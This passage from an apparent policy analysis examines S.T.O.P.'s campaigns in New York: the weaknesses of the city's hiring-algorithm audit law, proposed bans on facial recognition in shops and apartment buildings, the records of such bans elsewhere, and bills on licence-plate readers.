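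S.T.O.P. made a similar objection to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles published by the White House in 2022. In *Biden's AI Surveillance Blueprint*, an email to supporters, Cahn argued that the blueprint would normalise police use of AI, and called for a ban on facial recognition and predictive policing. But he acknowledged that it targeted "some of the worst AI offenders in hiring, housing, education, and finance". He seems to have been willing to accept rules for employers that he would not accept for the police, though he did not explain why. One possible reason is that hiring software could in principle be fair and useful, while S.T.O.P. regards police surveillance as harmful even when it is accurate.

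In *Transparency Washing in the Digital Age* (2021), the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute objects more broadly to "procedural fetishism", a preoccupation with procedures such as transparency that distracts from the power of technology companies and what they should be allowed to do. Local Law 144 fits this description well. It sets out how employers must measure a disparity but not how large a disparity is acceptable.

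Researchers who have studied the law mostly want to fix it. Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws hold software developers accountable and make audits a basis for enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues want tests that cover more groups and a public archive of all audits. A better law could also specify how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left these decisions to the auditors.

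Stoyanovich compares hiring software to food, medicine and bridges, which people expect to be safe and to work before anyone uses them. The comparison supports much tougher audits than New York's, because regulators can keep a dangerous medicine off the market. Zalnieriute's criticism would be weaker against an audit law that gave regulators the same power over hiring software, since the law would govern which tools employers may use as well as how they test them.

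Most of the evidence counts against this law more than against audits in general. Employers decide whether it applies to them, a bad result has no direct consequence, and DCWP waited for complaints from applicants who could rarely tell that anything was wrong. The groups that signed the 2020 letter had proposed remedies for the first two problems and a right to sue that would have reduced the third, but New York never tried them.

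Some problems would remain under a better law. Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and vendors may withhold their data. Auditors would depend on fees from the companies they assess, unless the city paid them. The companies that lobbied to narrow this law would presumably oppose a stronger one.

A moratorium would have raised the same dispute over definitions. In 2021 S.T.O.P. and its allies wanted the bill to cover any system that assists people in making employment decisions, including applicant tracking systems, which employers use to collect and sort applications. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use these systems, according to an industry report cited by Gerchick and colleagues. A moratorium that broad would have disrupted hiring at almost every large company in the city. Under the definition the Council adopted, employers could have declared their software exempt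 from the moratorium as easily as they did from the audits.

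## Facial recognition: the campaign for a ban and how bans have worked

S.T.O.P. accepted that better rules might one day make hiring software tolerable, but it makes no such allowance for facial recognition. In *Expand the School Ban, End the Use of Facial Recognition*, a January 2021 opinion piece in Gotham Gazette, Cahn and his colleague Caroline Magee wrote that a warrant requirement "still wouldn't be enough". They argued for a ban because the software makes mistakes and is dangerous even when it is accurate.

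### Errors and accurate tracking

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people. An ACLU headline from April puts the number at "more than a dozen". Both are probably undercounts, since suspects do not always learn how the police found them. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Software had matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence.

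The software has improved quickly. In controlled settings such as passport checks, it now makes a mistake about once in 1,000 attempts. A police search is harder because the picture is often poor and the software compares it with a whole database. Even if the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million mugshots would produce ten wrong matches on average, and if the culprit is not in the database, every match is wrong. FAS reports that error rates still differ by race and sex, and that the gaps may be wider in real searches than in tests.

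FAS recommends strict protocols for using the software, along with tools that warn officers when a result is unreliable. Measures like these might have kept Gatlin out of jail. The argument from errors therefore supports strict limits, or a moratorium until the software improves, at least as well as it supports a ban.

But the FAS report leaves out mass surveillance, and Cahn and Magee's second argument, that the police could identify everyone at a protest or a house of worship, would still apply if the technology were more accurate. According to EFF, police in Baltimore used facial recognition against people protesting police violence as early as 2015.

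James Dolan, the owner of Madison Square Garden in New York, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing his company. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that another of the company's venues used the software to correctly identify a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop, then turned her away because of where she worked.

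For migrants, the main danger is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its agents have a phone app that reportedly searches more than 200 million images, and people cannot refuse a scan, according to congressional testimony by Hamadanchy. A city or state ban on facial recognition would not stop a federal agency from using its own app, but it could reduce the data that businesses hold and ICE might obtain. Shahana Hanif, the council member behind the city's main bill, acknowledged that ICE's use of leaked business data was still theoretical, though a cyberattack in summer 2026 exposed data on MSG's visitors.

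The second argument better supports a permanent ban, yet the campaign often relies on the first. In EPIC's *Sign-On Letter in Support of Facial Recognition Legislation* (2024), the coalition objected that accuracy of up to 99% applied to middle-aged white men in laboratory conditions. When Mayor Mamdani paused a plan to scan the faces of Citi Bike riders, Dahl said the software would wrongly flag adults as too young to ride, according to S.T.O.P. Errors that lead to a wrongful arrest or a locked bicycle are easy to picture, but a vendor can answer complaints about them with better software.

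### From Lockport to the City Council

The first victory was in schools. Lockport, a town in western New York, had installed facial recognition in its public schools, and in December 2020 a new state law imposed a moratorium while the state studied the technology. Cahn and Magee called the law a ban, but the state education commissioner didn't impose a ban until 2023, by administrative order. S.T.O.P. now wants the legislature to write the ban into law, which would make it harder for a future commissioner to undo.

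S.T.O.P., Amnesty and other groups launched Ban the Scan on 26 January 2021 to outlaw government use of facial recognition, according to Amnesty International USA's *Civil rights groups, lawmakers call on NYC and NY State* (2021). The campaign later expanded to private use. A statewide version, launched in May 2024, supports four bills covering law enforcement, landlords, schools and public accommodations (businesses and venues open to the public). The public accommodations bill was back in committee in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

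The state has imposed one other limit on government use. Its 2024 budget barred the Metropolitan Transportation Authority from using facial recognition to catch people who don't pay subway fares. S.T.O.P. calls this a major win in *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before City Council Considers Bans* (2026).

The city campaign has two bills before the Council, Int. 0213-2026 on public accommodations and Int. 0428-2026 on landlords, and neither covers the police. S.T.O.P. told EFF that it also planned a city bill against all government use, but that nobody had introduced it. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* still lists only the two bills. Although S.T.O.P. exists to fight surveillance by local government, the citywide ban it has come closest to achieving is on facial recognition in shops and arenas.

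Notices in shops helped the campaign for a ban. Since 2021 New York City has required businesses to post a notice if they collect biometric information. In January 2026 the supermarket chain Wegmans used such notices to tell customers at a Manhattan branch that it collected data on their faces, eyes and voices (Guerrero, 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*). News coverage caused an outcry across the state. In May, Syracuse's council voted unanimously to ban biometric surveillance in most businesses, and S.T.O.P. (2026) urged New York City to do the same.

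Erie County, which includes Buffalo, enacted its own ban on 26 May. Businesses there may not collect, use, keep or sell biometric data, and face penalties of up to $5,000 a day if they do. The law exempts government agencies, according to *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* (Maung, 2026).

The Wegmans notices are the best evidence so far for S.T.O.P.'s belief that disclosure helps the public to demand bans, although supporters of the city bills argue, perhaps correctly, that disclosure has done little to slow the technology's spread. Shoppers learned from the notices that a particular store was scanning them. The police policies published under the POST Act were mostly too general for New Yorkers to learn anything comparable.

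### What the city bills would forbid

The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026) and *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026) summarise the two bills. Some details below on Int. 0213 come from its 2024 predecessor, the Council's *Int. No. 217*, which has the same main provisions. *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council* (Avery, 2026) describes when the landlord bill would take effect.

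| | Int. 0213-2026 | Int. 0428-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Public accommodations, such as shops, arenas and concert halls | Owners of multiple dwellings, such as apartment buildings |
| What they may not do | Identify or verify customers by face, voice, fingerprint, gait or similar traits, or sell the data | Install, activate or use biometric technology that identifies tenants or their guests |
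| Main exceptions | Government agencies; some data-security duties for businesses already under similar rules (both in the 2024 text) | Existing contracts |
| Enforcement | Customers can sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation | The Council's summary mentions no penalty |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law (2024 text) | 120 days after becoming law |

The 2024 text of Int. 0213 bans biometric identification and, as a separate rule, requires a business to get written consent before it collects biometric information. A customer who asks for a service that cannot work without biometric data consents to the collection, but the text has no provision that lifts the ban on identification when a customer consents. An arena might therefore be unable to offer a faster entrance to fans who choose to have their faces scanned.

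Under the 2024 text, a customer can sue at once over a scan or a sale of data, and can recover $500 if the business was merely negligent. If the business only failed to post a sign or get consent, the customer must give it 30 days to fix the problem before suing.

Support for Int. 0213 grew quickly in 2026. In March the city's consumer agency took no position on the bill because it lacked the expertise to regulate biometric technology, Levine (2026) said in *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*. In August, Levine told a rally outside MSG that it was "time to ban the scan". The Council's Progressive Caucus endorsed the bill that week, bringing it to 28 sponsors, a majority of the 51 members. But the bill also needed the backing of Speaker Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it. The landlord bill had neither a majority nor Levine's support.

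S.T.O.P. announced on 5 November that Mamdani had also endorsed Int. 0213, calling it an "important response to this kind of issue" in an interview with WIRED. On 13 November S.T.O.P. praised the Council for banning surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set what a customer pays, and renewed its call for the facial recognition bill, which the Council had not passed by then.

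### The case for keeping the technology

FAS reports that the NYPD made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in its first five years of using it, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The arrest figure does not show how many of those cases the police would have solved anyway, or how many ended in convictions. Still, a ban would probably leave some crimes unsolved. Cahn and Magee replied that the NYPD increasingly used the software for minor offences such as graffiti and shoplifting. Such use makes the benefits look smaller, but a city could address this by allowing searches only for serious crimes.

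Retailers say the technology helps them recognise repeat thieves without guards constantly watching. Fairway, another supermarket chain, argues that shoplifting raises grocery prices for everyone. These claims are plausible, but the retailers offered little evidence of how much theft the software prevents. Federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, after bad matches led staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

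Avery, speaking for the city's property owners, raised a harder case, in which a building with facial recognition could spot someone whom a court has ordered to stay away from a tenant. The Real Estate Board would let each tenant decide whether to give biometric data, but that would not help with an abuser, who is unlikely to consent to a scan. S.T.O.P. does not address protection orders in its statements on the bills. It generally replies that facial recognition discriminates and invades privacy, and Dahl denied that the technology would keep young Citi Bike riders safe.

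Business groups also want to let people choose the technology. Partnership for New York City's *New York City Council Committee on Technology Int. 213-2025* (2026) argues that biometric checks are safer than weak passwords and can speed up queues. It asks for exemptions for security, financial firms and customers who opt in. The security exemption would let shops keep scanning everyone for thieves, which is much of what the bill is meant to stop.

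Like S.T.O.P., EFF wants a total ban on government use of facial recognition, but unlike S.T.O.P., it would let private parties use the technology with prior written consent. It cites a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue over unauthorised use of their biometric data, under which Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. EFF worries that bans on private use would also stop useful work, such as the ACLU's test of Amazon's software on members of Congress or a campaigner's demonstration in a café. For this reason, it did not support Portland, Oregon's 2020 ban on private use in public accommodations.

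In an ordinary shop, EFF's rule and the New York bill would have nearly the same effect. A store cannot scan everyone who enters if it first needs written consent from each person, and Avery told the Council that getting that consent was impossible. They differ mainly over uses that customers choose, such as a faster line at a stadium. EFF would also bar businesses from charging people more or making them wait longer for refusing a scan. With that protection, EFF's objection to banning all private use is persuasive.

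Some people in San Francisco preferred a moratorium to a ban. *Statement on San Francisco's Ban of Facial Recognition Technology*, by the residents' group Stop Crime SF, conceded that the software was not ready in 2019 but expected it to improve and to help find missing children. The group also regretted that the city had made no exception for large events such as the Pride parade. Better software would answer the objection that facial recognition makes errors, but not the objection that it can track people accurately, which is especially strong for a parade.

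### How bans elsewhere have worked

San Francisco's ban restricted police use of facial recognition but did not end their access to it. Stop Crime SF won an amendment confirming that officers could receive and use private security video. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them since the ban. None produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department since their city's ban in 2020.

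Whether such requests are illegal depends on the ban's wording. EFF says that most bans on government use also prohibit agencies from obtaining or using information from someone else's system. DeGroff and Cahn had found that most let police use a match from a business or another agency. Both may be right if a ban forbids officers to ask for a match but lets them use one they didn't ask for. That distinction would be hard to enforce, since an outsider would have to know who contacted whom.

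Other places soon loosened their restrictions or let them expire. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and in 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's permission. The legislature gave permission a year later for software that scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023.

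New Orleans also illustrates the risk of regulating facial recognition instead of banning it. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending officers automatic alerts about wanted people, despite the limits the city set when it lifted its ban. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. One city's experience is not enough to establish whether police evade limits more readily than bans, but this is the kind of evasion S.T.O.P. expects.

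Critics can object that bans, like regulations, depend on the police to obey and on someone to notice when they don't. The searches for San Francisco and Austin support that objection. They also support the reply that a ban is easier to enforce once violations become known, because nobody has to judge whether the police had a good enough reason to search. But the public took years to learn about these searches.

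New York would have the same difficulty. City officials admitted at the March hearing that the city has no complete inventory of the biometric data its agencies collect, according to Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance*. If the Council banned government use now, it would not have a full list of the systems to shut down. A ban on police use would still need something like the POST Act to work.

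Int. 0213 relies on customers to enforce it. The lawyers MSG turned away knew they had been identified, but a shopper whom a camera checks against a list of suspected thieves might never find out. The current law requires stores to post a sign, but a store that broke the new law presumably wouldn't post one. Regular inspections by Levine's agency could help, though the agency said in March that its only power over biometric technology was to design the sign.

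### Licence-plate readers

Licence-plate readers are cameras that record passing cars, building up a history of where people drive. In October 2026, *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026), a Crow's Nest newsletter citing Spectrum News, reported that state lawmakers had passed a bill to regulate private readers and exempt police networks. The vote apparently happened earlier, because PRIA's *Requires policies for the use of automatic license plate reader systems* records a vote of 60 to 0 on 4 June for what seems to be the same bill.

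S.T.O.P. does not appear to have taken a public position on that bill. It has instead prioritised a bill by Assembly member Pamela Hunter and Senator Michelle Hinchey, which it says would forbid government agencies to use plate readers "except for certain purposes". The police could therefore keep the cameras. According to BillTrack50, the bill would require annual public reports, allow people to sue, and stop courts from using plate data that police obtained illegally. Central Current's *State lawmaker Pam Hunter pushing to regulate license plate reader surveillance* explains that the bill could also greatly shorten the time that police keep the data, and that it aims to keep local data out of state and federal surveillance programmes.

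At an Assembly hearing in November, police officials called plate data invaluable for solving crimes such as carjackings. Civil liberties groups asked for a rule requiring police to delete it within 48 hours (Campbell, 2026, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*). The New York Civil Liberties Union told lawmakers that keeping data in case it proved useful was "the logic of mass surveillance", but even it was asking for a limit.

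S.T.O.P. is willing to support limits on a police tool that tracks people, although Cahn and Magee had rejected limits, as opposed to a ban, for facial recognition. It does not explain why it treats the two differently. It may think that a ban on plate readers has no chance of passing, in which case the bill is one of the "incremental gains" its mission statement allows. The bill would also be easier to enforce than the POST Act, because defendants could ask a court to throw out plate data that police obtained illegally, and so would have a strong reason to find out how police got it.
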